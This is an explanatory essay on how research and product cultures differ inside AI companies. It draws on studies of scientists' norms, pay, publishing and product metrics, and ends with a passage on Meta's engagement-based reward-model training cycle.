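# Research culture and product culture in AI companies, and their effect on releasing models and judging risk

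## Research laboratories and product organisations inside technology companies

Companies that build large AI models employ researchers to study and improve them, and product managers to turn them into services that people use and pay for. Many of the researchers came from universities and brought academic habits with them. For most of the 2010s the two groups could work fairly separately. That became harder after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the chatbot's success made language models a business of their own. Researchers and product managers now argue over what to build, what to publish and when to let the public use a model. In popular accounts of these arguments, the researchers are cautious and the product managers are hasty.

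### What scientists expect of one another

The standard description of academic norms comes from *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), in which Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, set out four expectations that scientists hold each other to. He inferred them from what scientists wrote about their calling and from what made them indignant.

One of Merton's norms of science is that findings belong to everybody and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Merton called this "communism". Aviles and Vertesi (2026), rereading his essay, call it "communalism", and others call it "communality", the word used here. Scientists earn credit only for what they publish, so following the norm is mostly in their own interest. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), an essay by the directors of Stanford University's AI institute HAI, lists examples from AI,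 including ImageNet, a free collection of labelled photographs, and PyTorch, free software for building neural networks. PyTorch came out of Facebook, so companies have practised communality too.

Universalism is the rule that claims are judged by impersonal criteria, whoever makes them. AI researchers apply this rule largely through public benchmarks. Every group runs its model on the same test, so a score means the same whether it comes from a student or from Google. For *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, Sam Work (2016) interviewed twelve researchers in universities and companies. Some of those in companies played down the advantage of their employers' private data, because a result meant little until they had shown it on public data.

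Merton attributed scientists' disinterestedness to expert colleagues checking each other's results so thoroughly that cheating was unlikely to succeed, not to scientists being less selfish than other people. If a Google researcher tests Google's model against a competitor's, for example, other researchers expect her to report the result even if the competitor wins. Their ability to rerun the test gives her a selfish reason to do so, but that reason disappears if nobody outside Google can rerun it. Merton saw the same weakness wherever experts address lay people, who cannot check what they hear.

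Organised scepticism means withholding belief until others have examined the evidence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, appealed to it in an argument with Elon Musk on Twitter in May 2024. He wrote that research counts as science only if it is correct and reproducible, which requires a detailed publication and reviewers who check it. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, finds all four of Merton's norms in the exchange, though only sharing and scrutiny are clearly present and finding the other two requires a generous reading.

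Scientists do not always follow these ideals. *Normative dissonance in science* (2007) reports a survey of 3,247 American scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. Most subscribed to the norms, but on average they saw their colleagues' behaviour as closer to the opposite. Competitive fields did worse, and AI is very competitive. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, following earlier sociologists, describes a norm as a standard by which people judge conduct. Such a standard may not predict conduct well.

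### Laboratories and product managers

Merton wrote that sharing is incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he cited an 1897 American court ruling that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public. Companies nevertheless came to employ scientists in large numbers, usually in corporate research laboratories. The staff of these laboratories do research, often publish it, and do not have to ship products themselves.

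Managers were slow to accept the idea of a corporate research laboratory. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) quotes the head of American Bell Telephone's patent department, who said in 1885 that keeping a staff of professional inventors would never pay. General Electric opened a research laboratory in 1900, after better lamps from German chemists threatened its lighting business. A team at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947. In the 1960s, the chemical company DuPont's central research unit published more papers in the American Chemical Society's journal than MIT and Caltech combined.

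Many companies then withdrew from research. Its share of American business spending on research and development fell from about 30 percent in 1985 to under 20 percent in 2015, and DuPont closed its central laboratory in 2016. Arora and colleagues explain why such laboratories are hard to run. Research takes years and offers few milestones that a non-expert can assess, so a business division under pressure for quarterly results will underfund it. A company can protect the laboratory by insulating it from that pressure, but its researchers may then stop working on anything the company can sell. According to a former research director of IBM, the company even played down to investors its scientists' invention of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which later won a Nobel Prize, because it feared the news would lower its share price.

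*Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) describes how Google deliberately blurred the line between research and engineering. Teams usually wrote code fit for a live service from the first day, and the research group ran large services such as Google Translate. A research project succeeded if it had academic or commercial impact, ideally both. Google's researchers published 13 papers in 2003 and 279 in 2011, but Spector, Norvig and Petrov, all Google employees, conceded that people sometimes criticised the company for publishing too little. They also admitted that working so close to products probably favoured small improvements over new directions. The title "researcher" therefore covers different jobs, and a Google researcher in 2012 might have been more involved in launches than some product staff elsewhere.

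A product manager decides what a product should do and when it ships, and is responsible for its use and revenue. The job includes finding out what users want, choosing among features that engineers could build, and judging whether the remaining faults justify a delay. Good product work has its own standards of evidence. In *The Product Operating Model at Google*, Gilad, a consultant who worked on Gmail, recalls that the Gmail team routinely watched users try new designs, had employees use them before release, and analysed usage figures. Gilad adds that these checks lost much of their meaning once management had committed heavily to a single idea. The team could adjust the interface but could not question whether the idea was right, and testing became an item on a launch checklist. This is one former insider's memory of one company, but it suggests that a product organisation can believe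 in testing and still be unable to act on a bad result.

### From universities to companies, 2013 to 2022

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin. They used a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Google bought their three-person company in March 2013. That December Facebook hired LeCun from New York University to lead a new AI laboratory, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went to an academic conference to announce it. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose staff worked much like a university department. Press estimates collected by Sam Work put the price at 400 to 600 million dollars. By 2016 DeepMind had at least 144 researchers, 65 percent of them hired straight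 from academia, according to *Nature*.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Sutskever among its founders, and added a for-profit arm in 2019. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. By then, people with new doctorates in AI usually went into industry. Houssard cites an estimate of 70 percent.

Technology companies gave researchers data and compute, the processor time needed to train, test and run models, on a scale that universities could not match. Researchers also no longer had to write grant applications. One of Sam Work's interviewees felt less pressure on the direction of research in a company than at a university, where the next paper and the next funding application were always due. In return, companies gained the researchers' skills and a reputation that attracted more researchers. Interviewees understood that their employers allowed publication partly to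 build this reputation, and researchers criticised Apple at the time for publishing nothing. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues also find, in *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America*, that some firms fund research mainly to understand and use discoveries made elsewhere.

Research positions inside technology companies were already insecure before ChatGPT. By 2016, one interviewee had belonged to a corporate group of machine-learning "superstars" until the company laid off the whole group. Another was returning to a university because the company had turned to outside clients and its laboratory had moved to short-term projects.

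Companies had more reason to restrict research once they began selling the models themselves. Arora and colleagues argue that companies keep paying for research when they can use the results themselves and keep them from rivals in the same market. When Google earned its money from search advertising and Facebook from social media, a paper on neural networks gave away little of what either company sold. Publishing openly had also attracted researchers. Once the model was the product, the same paper could help a competitor sell a substitute, and experiments used processors that could have been serving customers. Stanford HAI's directors wrote in 2025 that DeepMind had stopped publishing technical details of its leading models and that Meta had announced drastic cuts to Facebook's old laboratory. The directors have an interest in the matter, since universities compete with companies for the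 same people and their essay asks for investment in university research. But they also call the retreat understandable, given how much models cost and how fierce the competition is.

### Culture, incentives and authority

People who describe conflict inside AI companies often say "culture" when they mean incentives or authority. Culture, in the narrow sense, is what people think good work is. Incentives are what a company pays and promotes people for, and authority is the power to decide. Sam Work's interviews include an example of each. One industry researcher confessed to "a phobia" of caring about companies and hoped never to care about user experience, which is a matter of culture. Another worked for a company that put new features first but gave researchers money for publishing, which is an incentive. A researcher who had worked in a rich company recalled having to ask the boss for a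 computer. The boss generally said yes, but a professor with far less money would have decided alone, which is a difference in authority.

A change in what researchers value, what their company rewards, or what it lets them publish can look the same from outside. Suppose a laboratory publishes a hundred papers one year and fifty the next. Its researchers may have come to value a system used by millions more than a paper. Or their values may not have changed, but the company has begun to promote people for launches. Or they may have written a hundred papers again, and a new reviewer is holding half of them back.

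Real data have the same gap. Houssard examined some 9,000 AI papers with public code and found that 23.2 percent of those by purely academic teams had gone from preprint, a version posted before peer review, to full publication. The share was 14.3 percent for mixed teams and 4.7 percent for purely industrial ones, though the purely industrial papers made up only about 5 percent of the sample. Houssard attributes the gap mainly to incentives, because academics' careers depend on publishing, while company researchers can choose what to publish. Spector and colleagues had given a more cultural explanation for Google's modest output, saying that its researchers had other ways to make an impact. A few of Sam Work's interviewees mentioned that the corporate setting could slow a paper down, which points to authority as a factor. All three explanations may be right, but the percentages don't show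 how much each factor contributes.

Hiring more safety-minded researchers will do little to change a company's release decisions if the researchers have no say over the launch date, or if they can veto a launch but their bonuses depend on not doing so.

### The claim, and the evidence for it

The claim to test is that these differences between researchers and product managers affect both release decisions and judgements of how dangerous a model is. Release decisions cover whether people outside the developing team may use a model, and under what limits. For the claim to hold, some models must have come out earlier, later or in a different form than they would have if the other group had prevailed.

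Merton's norms do not imply the popular picture of cautious researchers and product managers eager to release. Communality favours releasing a model, including its weights, and organised scepticism applies equally to claims that a model is dangerous and claims that it is safe. A product manager, who answers for what happens when people use the product, can have good reasons to wait. Researchers in companies may also differ from typical academics. *Twins or Strangers?* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2010) cites a survey of graduate students in which those planning a research career in industry cared less about independence and publishing than those who wanted to stay in universities. It also cites older work on how industrial scientists grow more commercial over time.

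Payroll, survey and publication data are the most systematic evidence. Sauermann and Stephan surveyed more than 5,000 life and physical scientists in academia and industry with the same questionnaire. They found clear differences between the sectors, but also that 60 percent of industrial scientists had published within five years and over half were "very satisfied" with their independence. The sample did not include AI researchers, and the study predates the hiring wave. Their warning against using publications as a proxy for the kind of research people do still applies. Pay records are evidence of what companies actually paid, but not of why a committee approved a launch in a particular week.

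Interviews give better evidence of motives but are easier to bias. Sam Work found interviewees by asking each for further names, promised them anonymity, and had to leave out the names of most of their employers, so the dissertation supports no conclusion about any one company. It is good evidence that certain attitudes existed in 2016, but it doesn't show how common they were.

Company documents are reliable about a company's official rules and aims. They are less reliable about what happened when the rules became inconvenient, because companies write them for customers, regulators and future employees. An admission against the company's interest, such as the remark by Spector and colleagues about small improvements, is more credible than the praise around it.

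Most of what outsiders know about how a particular company argued over a particular launch comes from press reports. Reporters often rely on unnamed staff, and people who talk to reporters have often quit or lost the argument. An account is more credible when a second outlet reports it from different sources, or when documents support it. Exactly what the company denies also matters, because a spokesperson may dispute the motive that sources gave without disputing the dates and events.

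## What AI researchers want from an employer, and what companies pay for it

Besides a salary, a company may offer a researcher permission to publish, freedom to choose her own problems or continue a project she began at a university, and colleagues, data and compute that she could not find elsewhere. Economists count such conditions as part of pay, because people accept less money to get them. If a scientist would take 60,000 dollars a year from a company that lets her publish but would want 80,000 from one that doesn't, permission to publish is worth 20,000 dollars a year to her. The company saves that money as long as it lets her publish, and has to pay it if it stops.

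### The price of permission to publish

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs, most of them postdoctoral researchers in temporary posts. He compared the offers each person had received, using the 66 people who had more than one research offer (166 offers in total). Firms that allowed publishing offered about 25 percent less pay than firms that did not.

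Comparing offers to the same person matters because scientists differ in ability. The invented scientist above has offers of $80,000 without publishing and $60,000 with it. A stronger colleague might have offers of $120,000 and $90,000. Either would have to give up a quarter of her salary to publish. If the weaker scientist takes the $80,000 offer and the stronger one takes the $90,000 offer, the one who publishes earns more, and anyone who compares their salaries may conclude that companies pay extra for publishing.

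Such pairs should be common, because credit for discoveries goes mostly to a few very able scientists. They therefore gain the most from publishing, and the companies that hire them gain the most from their contacts in the field. Stern found this problem in his own data. Across all offers, those that allowed publishing had salaries about 3 percent higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Among offers to the same person, those that allowed publishing had salaries about 24 percent lower (a coefficient of −0.27 on log salary).

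Companies may gain from publishing too, because scientists who take part in their field are better at using discoveries made elsewhere. The scientists may then bargain for a share of that gain. Stern's equation for the salary a company offers contains both effects:

$$w = \gamma\,[\beta_0 + (\varphi\beta - \alpha)\,S]$$

Here $w$ is the salary, $\gamma$ is the scientist's ability, and $\beta_0$ is the pay for each unit of ability at a company that does not allow publishing. $S$ is 1 if the company lets its scientists publish and pursue their own questions, and 0 if it doesn't. $\beta$ is the company's gain in productivity from this freedom, $\varphi$ is the scientist's share of that gain, and $\alpha$ is what she would give up for the freedom. Salaries fall when $\alpha$ is larger than $\varphi\beta$. In the invented example, $\beta_0$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 80 for the weaker scientist and 120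 for the stronger, and $\varphi\beta - \alpha$ is −0.25. If scientists get a share of the productivity gain, they value the freedom at more than the salary discount, because the share offsets part of what they give up.

Stern calculated that if salaries make up two-thirds of a research budget, a firm that pays its scientists 20 percent less can employ nearly 15 percent more of them for the same money. Earlier studies had found that drug companies with a strong scientific culture were more productive, and Stern estimated that lower salaries might account for about 40 percent of that advantage.

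Stern's 25 percent estimate is rough because more than nine in ten of the jobs allowed publishing, leaving at most about a dozen offers that forbade it. When he left out university jobs, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant. Other measures also showed a discount. Outside universities, firms with the strongest incentives to publish offered about 20 percent less than firms with the weakest. The published version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) keeps the conclusion, but its abstract gives no percentage. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an opinion essay by Schneier and Sanders (2026), puts the discount at roughly 20 percent, which is about the middle of Stern's estimates across all his measures.

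Stern's model also wrongly assumes that scientists of equal ability like publishing equally. Students who lean towards industry care less about independence, as mentioned earlier, and Roach and Sauermann's survey of doctoral students at three universities found that they also care more about money. A scientist who is indifferent to publishing will not accept a lower salary for it. She takes the 80, and the company that forbids publishing hires her without having to compensate her for the ban. It needs to pay a premium only if it wants people who mind the ban, and over time it may employ fewer and fewer of them.

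### How far universities and companies differ

*A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2011) gives a better idea of how common each attitude is. It uses the National Science Foundation's 2003 survey, described earlier, and includes only people with doctorates who did research as a main part of their job.

| | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Call independence "very important" in a job | 81% | 61% |
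| Call salary "very important" in a job | 37% | 47% |
| Are "very satisfied" with their independence | 78% | 51% |
| Published at least once in five years | 92% | 62% |
| Applied for at least one patent in five years | 16% | 50% |

Industrial scientists also earned about $25,000 a year more than academics on average. Over 90 percent of them worked in applied research or development, while about two-thirds of the academics did basic research. This accounts for some of the difference in independence, but a gap remained when Sauermann and Stephan compared people doing the same type of research.

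The averages differ between academia and industry, but most scientists in both want independence, and more of those in industry rate independence as very important than rate salary that way. *Conflicting Logics?*, the published version of the study, concludes that writers who contrast academic and commercial science overstate the difference and miss the variety within each. The 2011 version shows this variety within industry, where 71 percent of life scientists had published, compared with 54 percent of physical scientists, and scientists in larger firms were less satisfied with their independence.

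Companies may attract people who care less about independence, or people may come to care less once they work there. Among scientists who had graduated within the previous three years, 74 percent of academics and 60 percent of industrial scientists called independence very important, while 38 and 54 percent said the same of salary. These scientists had had little time to change, so much of the difference probably existed when they chose their jobs. Some of it may also come from what people think they ought to answer. Sauermann and Stephan warn that academics may feel obliged to say they value independence, while company scientists can admit to wanting money.

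In the same survey, scientists who were more satisfied with their independence generally earned more. Sauermann and Stephan don't treat this as evidence against a wage discount, because better scientists probably get both more freedom and more money, which is the problem Stern avoided.

None of these people were AI researchers, and Stern thought that biologists with doctorates might be an extreme case of scientists who like science for its own sake. His method and the direction of his result may well apply to AI. But AI pay has since risen steeply, and AI researchers depend on their employers for compute, so there is no reason to expect the same percentage.

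### The market for AI researchers

The best data on AI researchers' pay come from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They linked publication records to the US Census Bureau's confidential records of who works where and for how much, which let them follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, including those who stopped publishing. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. "Industry" covers every employer outside higher education, including hospitals. The records end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

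Between 2001 and 2021, the minimum pay among the best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers in industry more than tripled, from $595,000 to $1.94 million. In universities, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. All figures are in 2015 dollars. The industry figures exclude unexercised stock options, so the true gap is probably wider, and it has very likely grown since 2021. Schneier and Sanders mention a reported offer by Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

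Most AI researchers earn far less than these sums. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who left for industry with academics who moved to another university at about the same time. Three years later, those who left for industry earned 63 percent more, relative to the other group. For scientists in general, the difference was 23 percent. Comparing them with other movers makes sense because people who change jobs differ from those who stay, and a new job often brings a pay rise wherever it is.

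AI researchers left universities more often as pay rose. During the 2010s and early 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent, and about 70 percent of them stayed in industry for the next five years. From 2017 on, researchers under 40 moved more often to large firms at least twenty years old, while their moves to other firms did not increase. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. It worked best with amounts of data and compute that mostly large firms had.

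Companies competed hardest for young researchers with a track record. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) find in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave academia for industry. Schneier and Sanders quote an estimate from the study's model that a researcher five years into a career and among the most cited was 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than a ten-year veteran with average citations.

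Companies may seek out published researchers, or researchers who publish may simply be more interested in working for companies. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, separates these explanations using submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences. ICLR posts every paper submitted to it, with the reviewers' ratings and the final decision. For papers with middling ratings, acceptance is partly luck. The paper cites a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which a second round of reviewing rejected 60 percent of the papers that the first had accepted.

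One study compared accepted and rejected authors among the roughly 18,000 who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. The accepted authors were stronger to begin with, so the researchers weighted the rejected ones to match the two groups on ratings, age, education and earlier jobs. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. These effects are large, since fewer than one academic in a hundred in the wider sample of computer scientists moved to one of the six in a given year. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

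A lucky acceptance does not change what an author enjoys, so employers must account for most of the extra moves. The comparison depends on the matching, which cannot cover ambition or anything else missing from the records. Having a paper accepted made male students more likely to join the six companies and female students more likely to take tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent university post. Miserocchi and colleagues have not yet explained this difference.

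This makes the wish to publish harder to interpret. A researcher may want to publish because she thinks findings belong to everyone, because she enjoys being the one who found them, or because future employers will look at her papers and a few years of secret work would leave her with little to show. The wage discount Stern found remained after he controlled for each job's career prospects. The career motive may well be stronger in AI than it was for the biologists he studied, because the largest AI companies hire on the basis of conference papers.

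### When competition makes companies publish

If companies are short of researchers, researchers who want to publish can insist on it. Ahmed tested this idea in *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, using 200 million American job advertisements and 1.1 million publications. A growing laboratory both hires and publishes more, so a correlation between the two would prove little. Ahmed therefore used differences in how exposed each firm's business was to AI, which should affect how many AI researchers it needs but not directly how much it publishes.

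Firms that recruited harder published more AI papers, mostly in the fields where they were hiring. For the additional papers, they tended to choose less commercially valuable work, which let them show recruits that they published without telling rivals much they could use. A company's publication list is therefore a poor guide to how open it is about the work that matters most to its products. The argument that exposure to AI affects publishing only through hiring is open to doubt, since a firm with a lot of AI in its business may have more results to report whether or not it is recruiting.

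Later figures suggest that competition for staff is not enough to keep companies publishing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracks papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since, even though companies have been competing harder than ever for researchers. One explanation in the paper is that the remaining industry papers are close to academic research and contain code and data that no longer give their owners an advantage.

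By Stern's numbers, a company that pays 60 to researchers who may publish has to pay 80 if it takes that permission away. An increase of a third is large for a drug company in 1999, but it matters much less to a company that already pays its best researchers several times what a university would and expects to lose customers if a rival learns how its model works. AI companies may have bought back a right that they used to grant in place of salary. The new restrictions, which a later section describes, would then have cost them money but not necessarily staff. This is a guess, because none of the work described here repeats Stern's survey with AI researchers, and how much extra pay they would want for giving up publication is unknown.

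### What researchers produce after they move

Researchers who join companies publish much less. Two of the studies found this using different records and comparisons. Akcigit and colleagues found that, three years after the move, researchers who had left for companies wrote 64 percent fewer papers relative to academics who had changed universities. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points. They obtained over six times as many patents, though from a low base, since few academics patent at all. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six big companies with people who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, the company group published 57 percent fewer papers overall, 46 percent fewer in AI and 65 percent fewer in the rest of computer science.

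Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer-science papers a year as a result. They caution that the estimate could be too high, because people who joined the big companies had been publishing faster and faster beforehand, perhaps to get noticed, and some of them would have slowed down anyway. But if their output would have kept growing faster than their colleagues', the loss is larger than estimated. After the move, the researchers who moved published more AI papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations, but fewer highly cited papers in other areas.

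Figures for the whole field are consistent with this. Industry's share of American AI researchers rose from 48 to 68 percent, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 percent. A typical AI researcher in a company has therefore published far less than one in a university, though not necessarily because she had less to report.

Studies of novelty are harder to reconcile. Jurowetzki and colleagues find that researchers' papers tend to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. In 2024, Liang and colleagues compared papers by academic and industrial teams, and later writers summarise the results differently. Miserocchi and colleagues say that academics were more likely to produce novel work and that industry researchers got more citations. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) reports that industrial teams' papers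 were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited, and that these teams built more of the leading models.

Both summaries can be right. Researchers usually measure novelty by whether a paper combines sources that others rarely combine, and they measure disruption by whether later authors cite the paper instead of the older work it built on. A large experiment with a familiar method can score low on novelty and high on disruption, and companies with a great deal of compute run such experiments well. But all these measures depend on published papers, so if companies hold back their most original work because it is valuable, their researchers will look less inventive than they are.

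### Curiosity, money and compute

Researchers often say they follow the interesting problems. Sam Work's twelve interviews from 2016 support this, with the limits already described. Interviewees in both universities and companies gave freedom as the main reason for their choice. One was "in love with being a scientist" and especially enjoyed designing careful experiments. Another saw the chance to publish as the reward if their start-up succeeded. Several doubted they would have much say over the research agenda at a laboratory as large and hierarchical as DeepMind, and thought a smaller company would suit them better.

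Stern's study of biologists supports the same view, since they had to accept lower salaries to get scientific freedom. That is stronger evidence than an interview, where people can say they love science without giving anything up. In AI, too, more than 96 percent of academic researchers stayed in universities in any given year, although those who left did much better financially. However, not all of those who stayed had an offer from a company, and some earned company money without leaving. Akcigit and colleagues found that after 2017 a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs.

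Universities also give researchers less freedom to pursue their curiosity than they may appear to. One interviewee, mentioned earlier, felt more pressure to publish at a university than in a company. Half of the interviewees said there were too few faculty jobs for the people who wanted them, and one compared academia to "a Ponzi scheme". Others disagreed about the pressure and missed the time they had to think at a university. Someone who leaves under these conditions may be giving up on curiosity or trying to satisfy it elsewhere, and employment records don't show which.

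It is similarly unclear how much researchers join companies for the compute and how much for the pay. One interviewee said that some research on very large data sets was possible only in industry, so a researcher curious about those questions would have to join a company. But companies began to offer far more compute and far higher pay in the same decade, often in the same job. A young academic who joined Google in 2018 got the processors, data, colleagues and money together, and which of these she would have given up can't be determined from studies of where people went. Finding out would require interviewing people with several offers that differed in compute but not in pay, or the reverse, before they chose.

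Researchers' motives have probably shifted as the field has grown. Sam Work cites a 1990 survey of over 700 neural network researchers. Those who had entered the field before it became fashionable were more likely to say that it was intellectually compelling. Those who came during the wave of enthusiasm gave more weight to recent successes, available funding and financial reward. Many of today's AI researchers entered during a much larger boom. The median age of AI researchers in industry fell from 39 to 37 over the two decades that Akcigit and colleagues studied, while in universities it stayed at about 42. If the 1990 pattern still holds, a company that hires mainly young people in a boom will get more people who came for the opportunities and fewer who would have studied neural networks anyway.

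Belief in a mission is the hardest motive to weigh because none of these datasets records it. The six companies that Miserocchi and colleagues count as top firms exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, whose stated missions concern AI's effect on humanity. The 2016 interviews do show that purpose mattered to some people. Researchers in both sectors disliked military funding, and one had left a non-profit organisation partly because of it. Another, in industry, felt guilty about working for a large corporation and thought academia nobler, but had not returned to it.

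In principle, a mission could work like permission to publish, because people who believe in it would accept lower pay. Stern suggested testing for similar trade-offs in other professions, for example by asking whether health organisations that put fewer limits on treatment can pay their doctors less. An AI company with a mission might still pay high salaries to staff who believe in it, because it has to outbid rivals for the same people. Belief in the mission would not in itself make staff cautious about releases, since a researcher who expects a model to cure diseases has a reason to want it released soon.

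Company researchers often receive part of their pay in shares or stock options, which usually gain value when the company's products do well. A researcher who has never cared about users may therefore still lose money if a launch is delayed.

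## What product managers are measured on, and how those measures shape a model

Companies usually judge product managers by the number of daily users, retention (how many users come back), how much users pay, and whether features ship on time. These numbers arrive much faster than research results. In an AI product they all depend on the model, and the people who build the model generally report to someone else. A product manager can describe what users need, argue for it and appeal to a shared boss, but she usually can't order a researcher to work on it.

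*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. One was Nick Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart before he joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money, and who ran ChatGPT by 2025. He said that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial. His colleagues were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was, and they asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended it, saying that people's return shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

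### Bargaining between product and model teams

A product manager's bargaining power depends partly on whether the product or the model came first. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports interviews with 45 people in 28 organisations, from start-ups to large technology companies. Thirteen of the organisations built a model first and then a product around it. Where these had separate teams, the product team typically joined late and had little power to negotiate. In another thirteen, the product came first, and the model team worked to requirements it had often not helped to write. OpenAI resembles the model-first group, since it was giving other developers access to a language model in 2020, two years before it released ChatGPT.

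Product staff often promised things the model team could not deliver. One project manager wanted to claim that a system would produce no false positives, and a member of the model team had to explain that this would not work. Dates were also hard to promise, because building a model is closer to running experiments than to ordinary engineering. Nineteen interviewees said the uncertainty of machine learning made it hard to estimate how long a model would take. When time ran out, some teams deployed a poor model, and others postponed or cancelled the launch.

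The requirements that model teams received rarely went beyond accuracy and data security, and most of the teams did not feel responsible for testing anything else. Only two people from model teams had ever received a requirement about fairness. Nahar and Lewis interviewed few managers, recruited mostly outside the largest companies, and finished before ChatGPT existed, so their numbers may not apply to OpenAI or Google. But in any company, a quality can go untested because nobody asked for it.

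Both sides may disagree about whether the same model is any good. For *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018), Passi spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. One project tried to predict which customers would cancel their subscriptions. About 30 percent of the customers picked out by the better of two models did cancel, compared with about 20 percent for the other model. A business analyst had expected 80 or 90 percent and called his expectations "shattered". The data scientists came to think that 30 percent was respectable, because people cancel for reasons that no data set contains.

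Staff at the business that would use the predictions contacted 2,700 customers a month. The chief technology officer said it would be "gold" if those included all 500 who were about to leave. Only 18.5 percent of the people on such a list would cancel, so by the data scientists' score it would be worse than either of their models. He could still be right to prefer it, because losing a customer costs more than an unnecessary phone call. Product staff often know what each kind of mistake costs a business, which researchers seldom do.

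But knowing the business did not make people careful about evidence. The analysts called the results useful within minutes of seeing them, without checking any customer accounts, because the models gave the most weight to factors the business already watched.

### What contact with users reveals

A model can do well on every test its builders run and still fail in use. Many of the people Nahar and Lewis interviewed had seen this happen, usually because users supplied data that differed from the training data. One team's customers were fairly happy with a model's results but disliked how the system looked and worked, which no accuracy score would have shown. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data from their products in use, most commonly large technology companies. Organisations that had the equipment to do this strongly endorsed it.

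Deadlines can also expose faults, because they force people to put the parts together. In one organisation, the product team and the model team had made different assumptions about what the inputs would look like and found out only when they combined their work. An earlier deadline for a rough working version would have revealed the mismatch sooner. This is a good reason for a product manager to push for a version that runs, even when the researchers consider it unfinished.

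Product teams can also be wrong about what their own numbers mean. Microsoft Design's essay *The missing seat at the frontier team table* describes a team that tried to make conversations with its chatbot longer, since people spend more time on a product they enjoy. Sessions did get longer, but when researchers interviewed and watched users, they found that many were confused, kept rephrasing the same question and did not know how to finish. The team switched to measuring whether people completed their task, and repeat questions fell by nearly a third within two sprints, the short work periods of a software project. The essay argues for more user research, and it doesn't name the team or publish its data. The example is still useful because the interviews that revealed the mistake were also part of product work.

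### How a measure becomes part of a model

Before a company can train a model towards a goal, someone has to turn the goal into something a computer can count. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants software to find good salespeople. "Good" is hard to define, so the employer settles for applicants with high predicted sales. In their fieldwork, Passi and Barocas found that people negotiated such definitions, based partly on what data they had, and rarely discussed the ethics explicitly. For a chatbot, the goal might be a helpful conversation, while the available data are thumbs-up clicks, further messages and return visits.

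The most detailed public account of how such measures shape a model comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. Nobody can directly calculate how a small change to one of a model's billions of weights will affect users' behaviour, so the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for the users.

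To build it, trained annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The reward model gives each reply a score $r$, and the difference between two scores predicts which reply an annotator would choose:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If replies A and B have the same score, the predicted chance that an annotator will prefer A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A scores one point higher, and to 88 percent if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' own behaviour, and used two of them to select training examples. One predicted whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, and the other predicted whether the user would click thumbs-up.

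After that, the work went in a cycle:

1. The team trained the chat model to write replies with high scores, which produced several candidate versions.
2. It compared the candidates offline, meaning without real users, on engagement, safety and whether the characters followed their instructions.
3. It gave the best candidate to a randomly chosen group of users for seven days and compared their behaviour with that of users who still had the old version. This is an A/B test.
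4. If the new version did better, everybody got it, and their conversations supplied data for the next round.

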